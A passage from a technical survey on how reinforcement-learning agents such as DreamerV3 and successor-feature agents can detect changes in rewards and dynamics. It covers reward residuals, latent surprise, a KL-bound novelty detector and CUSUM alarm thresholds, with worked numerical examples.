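Here $\varepsilon_t$ is the observation error, $\rho_t$ the reward residual and $r_t$ the real reward. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.15 and the observation error is negligible, the first green item after an inversion has a residual of −2, so the agent learns from $0.15 \times 2 - 0.7 = -0.4$. The first red item has a residual of +2 and gives $0.15 \times 2 + 0.7 = 1.0$. Squaring removes the sign, so the agent gets the same bonus for discovering a loss as for discovering a gain. The bonus disappears once the reward model has learned the new rewards.

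The encoder behind the observation error is trained together with an additional network that predicts, from two successive images, which action the agent took between them. This teaches the encoder to ignore random flicker unrelated to the agent's actions. Otherwise, the agent could earn bonuses forever by watching noise.

The reward model's loss jumped when the reward function inverted, and the observation model's loss jumped when the pictures changed. The reward model then learned the new values almost at once, which is why the table shows a short spike for the learning model. In a run with an abrupt inversion every 500,000 steps, the reward model's predictions for green and red items followed the true values nearly perfectly. With PPO, the spike is even shorter because both models train only on the agent's latest experience.

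This is good evidence that each error can reveal its own kind of change, but the plots don't show whether it stays low during the other kind. The researchers plotted the reward model's loss only for reward inversions and the observation model's loss only for changes in the pictures. Each error might well have risen during the other kind of change too. A reward model that works from pictures will probably make mistakes on recoloured items even if their values are the same, as in the repainted room. The agent also kept learning after each inversion, so it may have moved into less familiar surroundings, which would have raised its observation error. The study also set no alarm rule, so it gives no false alarm rate or detection delay.

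A result in an appendix seems to contradict the proof that observations cannot reveal a reward-only change. With $\alpha = 0.85$, mostly a bonus for observation error, the agent did significantly better than plain PPO under both schedules of abrupt reward inversion. Under gradual inversions, plain PPO was already close to the best possible, and the bonus added little. The paper's explanation is that the reward model steered the agent towards unexpected rewards. But the paper gives no value of $\beta$ for these runs, and if $\beta$ was zero, the reward model had no influence on the agent.

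Other runs in the appendix make exploration the more likely explanation. The researchers tried three other bonuses that reward the agent for unfamiliar observations, and these did about as well under abrupt reward inversions. The inversions did not change the observations, so no method that depends on observations could have detected them directly. A bonus for acting more randomly did not help with the reward changes, so the kind of exploration matters.

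The bonus plausibly helps by keeping the agent moving and picking things up. With $\alpha = 0.85$ the real reward has a weight of at most 0.15, so an item that now loses the agent a point does little to discourage it, and it soon learns what the other colour is worth. Without such a bonus, an agent can get stuck avoiding every item, as a version of PPO with memory often did. This explanation doesn't require the agent to detect a change. Two runs would largely settle whether it is right: one that tracks the observation error across an inversion with the policy held fixed, and one that repeats the bonus experiment with $\beta$ set explicitly to zero.

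### Hidden causes, rare rewards and noise

A reward model can be wrong even when the environment hasn't changed. In one of Lee and colleagues' tasks, a robot gets a large reward on the exact step when a block first touches a bin. The camera doesn't show the moment of contact, and the images just before and after it look nearly identical, so even a person would have trouble picking the right frame.

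Squared error makes this worse. Suppose a reward of 1 arrives once, and the model predicts it one step early. The squared error is 1 at the step where the model predicted the reward and 1 at the step where the reward arrived, for a total of 2. Predicting zero throughout would have given a total of only 1. Lee and colleagues argue that this is why reward models learn to omit rare rewards. They plotted DreamerV3's predictions and found that its reward head missed many of these rewards. This happened even in Crafter, a Minecraft-like game where the state is fully visible, so hidden causes can't be the whole explanation.

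A monitor that waits for errors to grow will miss the removal of a reward if the reward model always predicts zero. When a reward of 1 comes once in a hundred steps, the model's residual averages +0.01. Removing the reward makes the task impossible, but it also makes the model perfectly accurate, so the residual drops to exactly zero.

DreamSmooth addresses this by spreading each reward over the neighbouring steps while keeping the total the same. With a uniform window of nine steps, a reward of 1 becomes nine rewards of 1/9. The agent stores only the smoothed rewards and trains on them, so a prediction that is off by a step or two now adds little to the loss. In Crafter, the model trained on smoothed rewards predicted rewards more reliably for 15 of 19 achievements. Enlarging the reward model made almost no difference, and neither of the two other loss functions tested solved the problem.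 Training more often on sequences that contain rare rewards helped, but less than smoothing did.

Better reward prediction didn't always produce a better agent. Performance improved on three robot tasks but fell in Crafter with the two symmetric kinds of smoothing, which spread a reward both backwards and forwards in time. The likely cause is false positives. Symmetric smoothing requires the model to predict rewards before the agent has earned them, and it predicted many that never came. Smoothing that used only past rewards produced fewer false positives.

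A monitor built on a smoothed model must smooth the incoming rewards in the same way. If it compares raw rewards with smoothed predictions, every ordinary reward produces a residual of +0.89 on one step and −0.11 on eight others. With a symmetric nine-step window, the monitor also has to wait four steps for the later rewards. Such a model's predictions also depend on the policy, because they include rewards the agent has yet to receive. An agent that starts turning away from the bin at the last moment causes negative residuals even though the reward function hasn't changed. A window over past rewards is safer for monitoring.

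### Reward weights in successor-feature agents

Some agents have a reward model built into their value estimates. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 paper, starts from the assumption that the expected reward is a weighted sum of features of each step,

$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s')^\top w .$$

The features $\phi$ describe what happened, and the weights $w$ determine how much reward it gives. Any reward can be expressed this way, because one of the features could be the reward itself. The agent also learns the successor features $\psi$, the discounted sum of the features it expects to encounter from now on under its policy. The value is $\psi^\top w$.

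In the two-platform room, suppose the two features indicate "on the left platform" and "on the right platform", with weights 0.9 and 0.1. Under the policy of always going left, $\psi$ is (10, 0) from the left platform and (9, 1) from the right, which gives the earlier values of 9 and 8.2. After the payouts swap, the correct weights are 0.1 and 0.9, which give values of 1 and 1.8 for the same policy. The agent doesn't have to relearn where its buttons lead.

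The agent finds the new weights from the reward residual. Chua, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way*, train $w$ only on the squared residual. Each step changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = \eta\,\rho_t\,\phi ,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In the room this is the running average again. While the agent keeps pressing "go left", the left weight falls from 0.9 towards 0.1 and the right weight stays at its outdated 0.1. The residual has shown that the left platform lost its value, but nothing in it indicates that the reward moved to the right.

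Learned features usually overlap, so adjusting $w$ to reduce the residual in one place also changes the predicted rewards in others. If the new reward rule depends on something the features leave out, no choice of $w$ will fit it. The residual then stays large however long $w$ trains, which is a useful sign that the features need work. Chua and colleagues block the reward error from altering the features, because training the features and $w$ on it at once can become unstable. They train the features on the error in the value estimates instead, so the residual can also rise because the features have changed and $w$ no longer fits them.

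Other agents adjust the weights differently. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) describes a version that starts each task with random weights, so the agent has to be told when a new task begins. In *A Biologically-Inspired Dual Stream World Model* (2022), the agent sets the weights to zero as soon as it predicts a reward above 0.9 and doesn't get one. This rule is fast and sensible where rewards are certain, but on a platform that gives a reward 95% of the time, it would erase a correct prediction about once every twenty visits.

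The evidence that these agents cope with changed rewards comes mainly from how much reward they earn. Chua and colleagues alternated two tasks that differed in where the reward was, in the dynamics, or in both, and their agent generally earned more than DQN. But in *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026), agents whose features come from the map's transition structure kept near-maximal returns each time the goal moved in a grid world, while DQN and Chua and colleagues' agent did not. Returns alone don't show whether the weights or some other part of the agent was slow to change.

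*Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) notes that most successor-feature research has kept the dynamics fixed and changed only the reward weights. It studies the case where the dynamics also drift, so the features have to adapt along with the successor features. A residual that would indicate changed weights under fixed dynamics may then come from features that no longer describe the situation correctly, and the agent needs its observation error to tell the two causes apart.

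## Reading reward surprise and observation surprise from a Dreamer-type agent

A Dreamer-type agent learns to predict images and rewards with a single world model, so a monitor can read both prediction errors without training anything extra. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023) presented the third generation, DreamerV3, which handled more than 150 tasks with one configuration, from Atari games to collecting diamonds in Minecraft.

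### The parts of the world model

At every step, the model updates a recurrent state $h_t$, a vector that summarizes what the agent has seen and done so far:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}).$$

Here $a_{t-1}$ is the last action and $z_{t-1}$ is the model's estimate of the previous state. Each estimate consists of several discrete variables, each of which takes one of a fixed set of codes. The model estimates the current state twice. Before the image $o_t$ arrives, a dynamics predictor uses only the past to give a probability distribution over the codes, $p(z_t \mid h_t)$, called the prior. After the image arrives, an encoder gives a second distribution, $q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)$, called the posterior, and the model draws $z_t$ from it.

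In the two-platform room, after the agent presses "go left", the prior puts nearly all its probability on codes that stand for the left platform. The image then shows the left platform, so the posterior barely differs from the prior.

Three small output networks, called heads, take $h_t$ and $z_t$ as input. The decoder reconstructs the image $o_t$, the reward head predicts the reward $r_t$, and the continuation head predicts a flag $c_t$ that is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. The reward head's input reflects the action that led to the image but not the next action, so $r_t$ here is the reward that arrives with $o_t$.

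The gap between the two state estimates is their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio of the posterior to the prior:

$$D_t = \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z_t\mid h_t,o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_t)\big] = \sum_{z} q(z\mid h_t,o_t)\,\ln\frac{q(z\mid h_t,o_t)}{p(z\mid h_t)} .$$

It is zero when the image adds nothing to what the model expected. With it, the training loss for a recorded sequence reads

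$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_q\sum_t\Big[-\ln p(o_t\mid h_t,z_t)-\ln p(r_t\mid h_t,z_t)-\ln p(c_t\mid h_t,z_t)+\max(1,D_t)+0.1\,\max(1,D_t)\Big].$$

The first three terms train the heads and, through them, the encoder and the recurrent state. The last two have the same value apart from their weights, but the one with weight 1 moves the prior towards the posterior, and the one with weight 0.1 makes the posterior easier to predict. Neither has any effect while $D_t$ is below 1 nat, so that training can concentrate on the heads.

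### Two monitors from one model

The latent surprise is $D_t$ itself, and the reward surprise is the reward head's negative log-probability,

$$S_t = -\ln p(r_t\mid h_t,z_t).$$

To compute the two signals while the agent acts, the monitor updates $h_t$, computes the prior, receives the image, and then computes the posterior and $D_t$. It then evaluates the received reward under the reward head's predicted distribution. The reward head must take the posterior as input, because the posterior includes information from the actual image. If it takes the prior instead, the two signals can mix, as they can along imagined paths like those of Domberg and Schildbach.

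The monitor should log $D_t$ without the 1-nat floor, because the floor would hide every change below it. Even in a perfectly predictable room, $D_t$ need not settle at zero, since training does not push it below 1.

Latent surprise can miss changes that the encoder does not represent. If the walls change colour and the encoder maps the new colour to the old codes, $D_t$ stays low while the decoded image shows the wrong colour. A monitor that has to detect changes in appearance should therefore also track the error of the decoded image. For changed episode endings, the continuation head gives a signal, $-\ln p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t)$, that takes little computation.

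### What a reward-only change does to each

With the weights frozen, the latent surprise $D_t$ cannot respond to a reward-only change. The first recurrent state is fixed, and each later one depends on the previous recurrent state, the previous estimate and the previous action. Each posterior depends on the recurrent state and the image. $D_t$ is therefore a function of the images, the actions and the random draws of $z$. Rewards enter only the loss, which a frozen agent doesn't compute. The policy chooses its actions from $h_t$ and $z_t$ alone, so its actions don't depend on rewards either, and the proof that observations cannot reveal a reward-only change applies.

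This holds even when the input contains information about the agent's progress. In Minecraft, Hafner and colleagues give the agent a list of the largest number of each item it has held in the episode, so that it knows which of the twelve rewarded milestones it has passed. If one of those milestones stopped giving a reward, the list would look the same as before, because it records items, not rewards. When the agent reached that milestone, the reward head would predict +1 but the actual reward would be 0.

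Latent surprise can change once training resumes on the new rewards, because the gradients of the reward loss and the value estimates run back through $z_t$ and $h_t$ into the encoder. How much the encoding shifts depends on what changed. After the payout swap, only the reward head has to change, because the codes already distinguish the platforms, as the decoder requires. If the reward instead now depends on a small lamp that the encoder used to ignore, the encoder has to start representing the lamp. If the lamp flickers at random, the prior can't predict it, and $D_t$ rises even though the lamp's behavior hasn't changed.

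Because of the 1-nat floor, neither KL term corrects a mismatch between the prior and the posterior while $D_t$ is below 1. If the encoding drifts during retraining, $D_t$ can therefore rise from, say, 0.3 to 0.9 and stay there. A monitor on an agent that is still training should either ignore rises that stay under 1 nat or compute $D_t$ from a frozen copy of the world model.

Another option is to stop the reward and value gradients from reaching the encoder. Hafner and colleagues did this in an ablation (an experiment that removes one component) on 14 tasks and found that DreamerV3's performance depends mostly on the gradient from image reconstruction, unlike that of most earlier agents. With the reward and value gradients blocked, retraining on new rewards changes the reward head and the policy but not the encoding, except through any new places the agent visits. The loss in performance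 varies by task, because in some tasks the reward depends on details that reconstruction misses.

### Reading surprise from DreamerV3's reward head

Rewards differ enormously in size between tasks, so DreamerV3 compresses them. Its symlog function is

$$\operatorname{symlog}(x)=\operatorname{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1),$$

which maps a reward of 1 to 0.69, 10 to 2.40 and 1,000 to 6.91, and treats negative rewards the same way. The reward head outputs a probability for each of a row of bins that are evenly spaced on this scale, from −20 to 20. On the original scale, the bins lie close together near zero and far apart at large values.

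A reward usually falls between two bins. The training target, called a two-hot encoding, splits a total weight of 1 between those two bins, with more weight on the nearer one. The loss is the cross-entropy between this target and the head's probabilities. To compute the residual, the agent uses a single predicted reward, which is the average of the bin values weighted by their probabilities.

This loss overstates the surprise by the entropy of its target, and subtracting that entropy corrects it. For example, *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) uses 255 bins between −10 and 10 in a reproduction of a later Dreamer. A reward of 0 falls exactly on a bin, so its target has no entropy. A reward of 1 falls between bins at about 0.877 and 1.031, and gets weights of 0.20 and 0.80. Even a head that predicts this reward perfectly has a loss of 0.50 nats, which is the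 entropy of that split.

For a head that has learned the left platform's payout probability of 0.9, the numbers are as follows.

| Left platform | Loss as computed (nats) | Surprise, after subtracting the split (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| A payout arrives | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| No payout arrives | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Average per visit before the swap | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Average per visit after the swap | 2.13 | 2.08 |

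The average corrected surprise is $0.9 \times 0.11 + 0.1 \times 2.30$ before the swap, and the two weights switch afterward. This raises the corrected surprise by 1.76 nats per visit. The raw loss rises by 1.35 nats, which is less because the constant applies only to payouts, and these are less frequent after the swap.

Surprise alone misses improvements, but the monitor can detect them by subtracting the entropy of the head's output from the raw loss at each step. If the head's prediction is right, that entropy equals the expected loss, so the difference averages zero. It averages +1.35 after the swap and −0.17 if the platform gives a reward every time, so a monitor that watches for departures from zero in both directions detects both changes.

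Surprise also doesn't measure how large a change is, because the loss depends on the probabilities of the bins and not on their values. If a platform has always given a reward of 1 and the head gives the bins around 2 and around 100 the same tiny probability, a reward of 2 is exactly as surprising as a reward of 100. The residual measures the size of the change, so both are worth logging.

DreamerV3 limits latent surprise but not reward surprise. The encoder and the dynamics predictor mix their output with 1% of a uniform distribution, so no code has zero probability. In the 200-million-parameter model, which has 64 codes per variable, this caps each variable's contribution to $D_t$ at $\ln 6400 \approx 8.8$ nats. Hafner and colleagues list no such mixture for the reward head. A single reward that falls in a bin the head gave a one-in-a-billion probability adds 20.7 nats, about as much as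 ten visits to the swapped platform. Adding the same 1% mixture when reading out the probabilities would cap the raw loss at about 10 nats with 255 bins, without retraining.

Older Dreamer agents give a weaker signal. Their reward model is typically a Gaussian whose loss amounts to the squared residual (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2023, *HarmonyDream*). With a fixed width of 1, the average surprise on the left platform rises by 0.32 nats after the swap, from 0.96 to 1.28. The Gaussian can't represent that a payout is either 0 or 1, so it treats a missing payout as an ordinary deviation from 0.9. The DreamerV2 settings that Zollicoffer and colleagues used also pass rewards through the tanh function, which flattens large values. Changing a reward from 3 to 30 moves the training target by 0.005, compared with 2.05 on the symlog scale.

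### When the image loss drowns the reward loss

The surprise calculations depend on the reward head having learned the old payouts, but in practice the training loss may contribute little to that learning. The image loss sums an error over every colour value of every pixel, 12,288 values for a 64-by-64 colour image, while the reward loss covers a single number. Ma and colleagues measured both losses in DreamerV2 and found the reward loss about a hundred times smaller.

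Multiplying the reward loss by 10 or 100 made agents learn three simulated robot tasks from much less experience. The tasks were pulling up a lever, pulling a handle sideways and hammering a screw into a wall. World models trained with different weights on one fixed set of recordings of the lever task suggest why. In a sequence where the robot failed to lift the lever, the default model predicted inaccurate transitions and rewards because it had learned to associate the robot's movements with the lever's. With a weight of 100, the model predicted both correctly, and its internal states also predicted the true positions of objects better.

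Dropping the image loss altogether did worse than keeping it, with widely varying results, so rewards alone don't teach the model enough. *HarmonyDream* therefore learns a scale $\sigma_i$ for each of the image, reward and KL losses by minimizing

$$\sum_i \frac{\mathcal L_i}{\sigma_i}+\ln(1+\sigma_i).$$

If a loss averages $L$, the best $\sigma$ scales it to $2/(1+\sqrt{1+4/L})$. An image loss of 100 then becomes 0.99 and a reward loss of 1 becomes 0.62, so the ratio between them shrinks from a hundred to one to less than two to one. Agents with this change gained 10 to 69 percentage points in success rate or score on visual robot tasks. Gains were marginal where images are clean and the important objects are large, as in Crafter and the standard simulated-body tasks.

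DreamerV3 came out while work on *HarmonyDream* was under way. Its symlog function changes the scale of individual numbers, but one reward still competes with thousands of pixel values. *HarmonyDream* also improved DreamerV3 on robot tasks, on Atari games with little training data and on a Minecraft hunting task, which suggests that the imbalance persists there. This result is compatible with the finding of Hafner and colleagues that reward gradients matter little, because cutting off an already weak gradient has little effect, while strengthening it can still help on tasks that depend on a small object.

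The imbalance has two consequences for a monitor. First, a reward head that mistakes a failed lift for a successful one produces negative residuals even when the environment hasn't changed, so the monitor's normal level has to come from the trained agent's actual errors in each situation. Second, the loss terms should be tracked separately, not added into one total surprise. The payout swap adds about 1.8 nats per step, which is lost in the noise of the total if the image term fluctuates by 20 nats between steps, but is obvious in the reward term alone after a few visits.

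### A detector built on latent surprise

The most thorough published test of latent surprise as an alarm is the one by Zollicoffer and colleagues, whose detector reads a frozen DreamerV2. Most detectors need a threshold that somebody tunes, and tuning requires some idea of the changes to come. To avoid this, the method compares the latent surprise with a limit that the model computes afresh for each image:

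$$\mathrm{KL}[q(z_t\mid h_t,o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_t)]\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}[q(z_t\mid h_t,o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_0)]-\mathrm{KL}[q(z_t\mid h_t,o_t)\,\|\,q(z_t\mid h_0,o_t)].$$

Here $h_0$ is an empty history, and the left side is $D_t$. The first term on the right is the distance from the full estimate to a blind guess, made with neither history nor image. The second is the distance from the full estimate to an estimate made from the image alone. The right side is therefore large when the image-only estimate is much closer to the full estimate than the blind guess is. The detector reports a novelty when the inequality fails. This always happens when the image-only estimate is farther from the full estimate than the blind guess is, because the right side is then negative and $D_t$ never is.

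Suppose one binary variable codes for the platform in the room. The blind guess gives each platform 0.5. After "go left", the history gives the left platform 0.97, the image alone gives it 0.98, and both together give it 0.99. The left side of the inequality is then about 0.01 nats and the right side 0.63, so the detector does not fire. If the controls have been reversed, the image shows the right platform, so the image alone gives that platform 0.98 and both together give it 0.99. The left side of the inequality jumps to 3.4 while the right side stays at 0.63, and the detector fires at the first press. If the payouts swap instead, all these numbers stay the same and the detector does not fire.

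The bound is approximate because its derivation assumes that training has brought the KL loss to zero and that the model can represent the true distribution. Zollicoffer and colleagues point out that KL divergence is not a true distance, so the inequality can also fail without any novelty. In practice, the inequality held for the trained model in unchanged environments, with the right side staying above the left. Early in training, the left side is larger and the detector marks everything as new.

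They trained agents to near-optimal play and then ran them, without further training, in altered versions of MiniGrid (a small grid world in which the agent fetches a key and opens a door), four Atari games, and four simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control suite, which the agent saw as images. The alterations included broken doors, invisible cars, stronger gravity, heavier poles, longer limbs and noisy images, and none changed only the reward.

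The main competing method was RIQN, a set of five networks that predicts the features of the next observation and accumulates the prediction errors until they pass a threshold. The researchers trained it on a million normal steps and tuned its settings for each environment, while the KL bound had nothing to tune. The table gives some of the results. Delay is the average number of steps from when the change first became visible to the alarm. AUC is the probability that a novel step scores higher than a normal one, so 0.5 is chance.

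| Change | KL bound: delay | KL bound: AUC | RIQN: delay | RIQN: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, movement actions reversed | 0.01 or less | 0.991 | 2.34 | 0.890 |
| Kangaroo, player moved to another floor | 9.9 | 0.787 | 166.3 | 0.541 |
| Seaquest, gravity drifts | 45.8 | 0.949 | 157.3 | 0.390 |
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 52.6 | 0.708 | 347.5 | 0.505 |
| Walker, high friction | 5.93 | 0.99 or more | 13.6 | 0.722 |
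| Cartpole, much heavier pole | 49.2 | 0.774 | 5.75 | 0.890 |
| Quadruped, high joint damping | 112.9 | 0.507 | 103.0 | 0.489 |

The false alarm rates differ even more than the delays. The KL bound's rate was 1% or less in every unchanged environment. RIQN's was 52% in MiniGrid and averaged 31% on Atari and 28% on the simulated bodies, with a peak of 68% on one version of Cartpole. With so many false alarms, RIQN's short delay for the heavier pole is of little use. The KL bound also ran about 500 times faster than RIQN on Atari and about 1,300 times faster on the simulated bodies, but it couldn't tell extra joint damping in the quadruped from normal running. A simpler method that compares the images decoded from the prior and the posterior detected the drifting gravity and the disabled arm sooner than the KL bound, but it needs a tuned threshold.

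The bound also applies to some other world models, but with weaker results. On the Atari game Freeway, a version for a transformer-based model took 3 to 13 steps to detect changes that the DreamerV2 version detected immediately. Models that generate images directly by diffusion, a process that turns noise into a picture step by step, have no pair of state estimates to compare, so the researchers compared images instead.

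One of their experiments resembles a change of goal. They disabled the goal square in MiniGrid and counted a detection as correct if it fell on a step where the agent interacted with the fake goal. The KL bound's accuracy was 0.49 and RIQN's was 0.21. Most of the early alarms came when the agent walked back from the left side to the right through an open door. It had never needed to look through the door from that side during training, so the view was new to the model although the layout hadn't changed. After training from both sides of the map, accuracy rose to 0.91.

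Even this test changes the dynamics along with the reward. Reaching the goal normally ends a MiniGrid episode, but with the goal disabled the agent stays in the grid and receives another image. In training, no image ever followed that step, so the alarm at the fake goal is a response to the changed dynamics. If the square had still ended the episode but given no reward, the images and the bound would have been the same as in training. The experiment does show that an agent's habits can produce latent surprise in an unchanged world. The remedy, broader exploration before deployment, would also help the reward head.

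### Do the objections to reward signals apply to a residual?

Zollicoffer and colleagues left reward decline out of their detector for reasons that concern the agent's total reward over time. A per-step reward residual behaves differently because it subtracts the reward the agent should have received in that place.

The clearest advantage of the reward head's residual is that it reveals a change in rewards sooner. In the example of the hall with two doors, the agent gets 10 in the green room and 0 in the red one, each half the time. Suppose the green room's reward drops to 5. The average reward per round then falls by 2.5, but single rounds have a standard deviation of 5, so a detector that tracks the average needs about 36 rounds before the drop reaches three standard errors. The reward head predicts exactly 10 in the green room, so the residual is −5 on the first visit, which comes after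 two rounds on average. When payouts are random, as on the platforms, detecting the change from the residual takes several visits, but a run of red rooms still doesn't look like a change in the rewards.

Sparse rewards remain a problem, though a smaller one. When an agent receives a reward only once in a thousand steps, a decline in its average reward is very hard to detect, while the residual is informative everywhere the agent goes. But the reward head must first have learned to predict the rare reward, and Lee and colleagues found that DreamerV3's often doesn't.

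The paper also objects that a reward signal may point to the wrong cause, because total reward can drop when the ground is slippery as well as when the payout rule changes. A reward head that predicts from the actual image largely avoids this problem, as the reversed-controls case showed, but it can still be wrong when the images are unfamiliar.

The warning about safety still holds. If a previously harmless action now brings a penalty of 100, the reward residual rises only after the agent has taken the penalty. If the physics changes, latent surprise can give an earlier warning, because an unexpected slide appears in the images before the crash.

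### Using surprise to reject bad inputs

In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (December 2025), Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues use latent surprise to decide which sensors an agent should trust. They added noise to the sensors of DreamerV3 agents in a driving simulator and a set of safe-navigation tasks, and found that latent surprise rose with the strength of the noise. Their agent first computes the surprise that each sensor would cause alone, then switches sensors off one at a time, starting with the most surprising, and acts on the combination with the lowest surprise. They trained the world model with randomly missing sensors so that a blank input would not itself be surprising. In driving tests with up to five failed sensors, this agent kept more of its score than an ordinary agent did, and more than an agent that was also trained with missing sensors but had no rule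 for choosing which sensors to use.

For agents with a single camera, the main version scores each image by how badly the model reconstructs it without using the history. If the error is five standard deviations above normal, the agent ignores the image and continues from its own prediction. Another version uses latent surprise as the test. With 75% of the images corrupted by random pixel noise, this version scored 242, against 572 for a classifier trained to recognize that kind of noise. Under glare, which the classifier was not trained on, the surprise test scored 100 and the classifier −578. The standard deviations between runs were 130 or more in these cases, so only the largest gaps mean much.

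In all these tests, reward was used only to score performance. If the payouts were swapped, such an agent would still trust its cameras and carry on as before. The method also makes changes in the physics harder to monitor, because it selects the inputs that agree best with the old model. If the walls have really been repainted, the agent may treat the camera as broken and keep acting on what it remembers. A monitor on such an agent should record the surprise of all inputs before selection, since the selected inputs have low surprise by design.

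### Dreamer 4 and models trained without rewards

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4, which learns about rewards later in training than its predecessors. It starts by learning from videos and actions alone. One network compresses video frames, and a second predicts the compressed frames that follow from the actions. At this stage the system models only observations, so a payout swap would not change any of its errors. A second stage adds a reward model and a policy to the existing network and trains them, and a third improves the policy inside the model's own simulations. Training divides each loss by a running estimate of its typical size to handle the imbalance between image and reward losses.

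In the reproduction in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, the reward head and the policy read from a few dedicated vectors, called agent tokens. These can draw on everything else in the network, but nothing else can draw on them, so the reward side can't influence the predicted images when the model runs. During training, though, gradients from the reward loss still flow back into the part that predicts images. The paper measures the effect by training one copy of the model for 30,000 further steps with a reward head and one without. Image reconstruction scored 35.68 and 35.67 decibels on a standard measure of fidelity, which is practically the same. This suggests that one can attach a reward head to an observation-only model without spoiling its images. But the rewards followed one rule throughout, and fidelity is a coarser measure than surprise, so the result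 doesn't show what happens to observation error when the rewards change and training continues.

The same head predicts rewards for the next eight steps, with a separate distribution over bins for each. A monitor should use the distribution for the nearest step, because later rewards depend on what the agent does next, so a new policy could make those predictions wrong even if the payouts haven't changed. Dreamer 4 also lacks the prior and posterior whose divergence defines latent surprise. The closest substitute is the distance between the predicted and actual compressed frames, and the monitor has to learn from normal running how large that distance usually is.

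*MuDreamer* (2024), by contrast, learns its world model without reconstructing images, so rewards and other task signals have more influence on what its encoding keeps. After a reward change, further training is therefore likely to disturb its latent surprise more than DreamerV3's. For this kind of agent, a frozen copy of the encoder is worth the extra memory.

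## Turning two error streams into alarms

A monitor that records a reward residual and an observation error at every step still needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. On the left platform, one visit in ten gives no reward even when nothing has changed, so a rule that reacts to the first missing reward would often raise false alarms. A rule that waits for a hundred visits would almost never be wrong, but the agent would lose about 80 units of reward in the meantime. The usual solution is to add up the evidence from each step and raise the alarm when the total passes a threshold.

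### The cumulative-sum test

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, compares two probability distributions. One, $p_0$, describes the data before the change, and the other, $p_1$, describes the data after it. For each new data point $x_t$, the test computes the log-likelihood ratio

$$L_t=\ln\frac{p_1(x_t)}{p_0(x_t)},$$

which is positive when the point is more probable after the change than before it. The test then updates a running sum,

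$$W_t=\max(0,\;W_{t-1}+L_t),\qquad W_0=0,$$

and raises an alarm as soon as $W_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$.

Without the reset at zero, the sum would keep falling as long as nothing changed, because $L_t$ is then negative on average. After 1,000 ordinary visits to the left platform it would be about −1,760, and after a payout swap the agent would need another 1,000 visits to bring it back to zero.

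A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and a longer delay. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection*, cite two classic results that quantify this trade. They define the false alarm rate as one divided by the average number of steps until an alarm when nothing ever changes. Setting $h=|\ln\alpha|$ keeps that rate at or below $\alpha$. The worst-case average delay is then approximately

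$$\frac{|\ln\alpha|}{\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p_0)}$$

when $\alpha$ is small, and in that limit no other test with the same false alarm rate is faster.

After the change, $L_t$ averages the KL divergence between the new and old distributions, so the sum grows by that much per step on average. The number of steps it takes to reach the threshold $h$ is therefore about $h$ divided by the divergence, which is the delay formula. Making false alarms ten times rarer raises $h$ by $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, however rare they already are.

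### The payout swap, visit by visit

The swap cuts the left platform's reward probability from 0.9 to 0.1, so an unrewarded visit there adds $\ln(0.9/0.1)=2.197$ to the sum, and a rewarded visit subtracts the same amount. With $\alpha = 1/1000$, the threshold is $\ln 1000 = 6.91$. Three unrewarded visits in a row bring the sum to 6.59, and a fourth brings it to 8.79 and raises the alarm.

The divergence is $0.9\times2.197-0.1\times2.197=1.758$ nats per visit, so the formula predicts a delay of $6.91/1.758=3.9$ visits. Because the sum moves in fixed steps, we can also compute the averages exactly.

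| Unpaid visits in a row that raise the alarm | Threshold | Average visits between false alarms | Average delay after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.20 to 4.39 | 110 | 2.3 visits |
| 3 | 4.39 to 6.59 | 1,020 | 3.6 visits |
| 4 | 6.59 to 8.79 | 9,220 | 4.8 visits |
| 5 | 8.79 to 10.99 | 83,030 | 6.1 visits |
| 7 | 13.18 to 15.38 | 6.7 million | 8.6 visits |

The actual delay at $\ln 1000$ is about one visit longer than the formula predicts, because the sum overshoots the threshold and because a rewarded visit sometimes lowers it. False alarms are also much rarer than the guarantee of one in 1,000. Requiring one more unrewarded visit makes false alarms about nine times rarer and adds 1.25 visits of delay. An agent that acts ten times a second and is allowed one false alarm a day needs a threshold of about $\ln 1{,}000{,}000 = 13.8$, and it would still notice the swap in under a second.

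The old probabilities should come from a frozen reward model. If the model keeps learning at a rate of 0.1, the average gain per visit shrinks from 1.76 nats to about 0.2 after ten visits.

For rewards that vary continuously, the test can use the residual directly. If the residual has a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the change shifts its average from 0 to $\Delta$, then

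$$L_t=\frac{\Delta}{\sigma^2}\Bigl(\rho_t-\frac{\Delta}{2}\Bigr),$$

and the divergence is $\Delta^2/2\sigma^2$. At the threshold of 6.91, a shift of three standard deviations takes about two steps to detect, a shift of one takes 14, and a shift of half a standard deviation takes 55.

### When the new distribution is unknown

The designer of a monitor seldom knows what the payouts will be after a change, but a rough guess is often good enough. Suppose the designer expects the left platform's payout probability to fall to 0.5 and it actually falls to 0.1. Each unpaid visit then adds 1.61 to the sum and each paid visit subtracts 0.59, so the sum rises by an average of 1.39 per visit. The predicted delay is 5.0 visits, compared with 3.9 for a correct guess.

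If the left platform starts giving a reward on every visit, a test for a drop in reward probability never raises an alarm, because every visit lowers its sum. The monitor needs a second sum to detect improvements. If that sum assumes a new probability of 1, each reward adds $\ln(1/0.9)=0.105$, so the alarm takes 66 rewards in a row. It takes this long because the improvement is small and the old rule already rewarded most visits.

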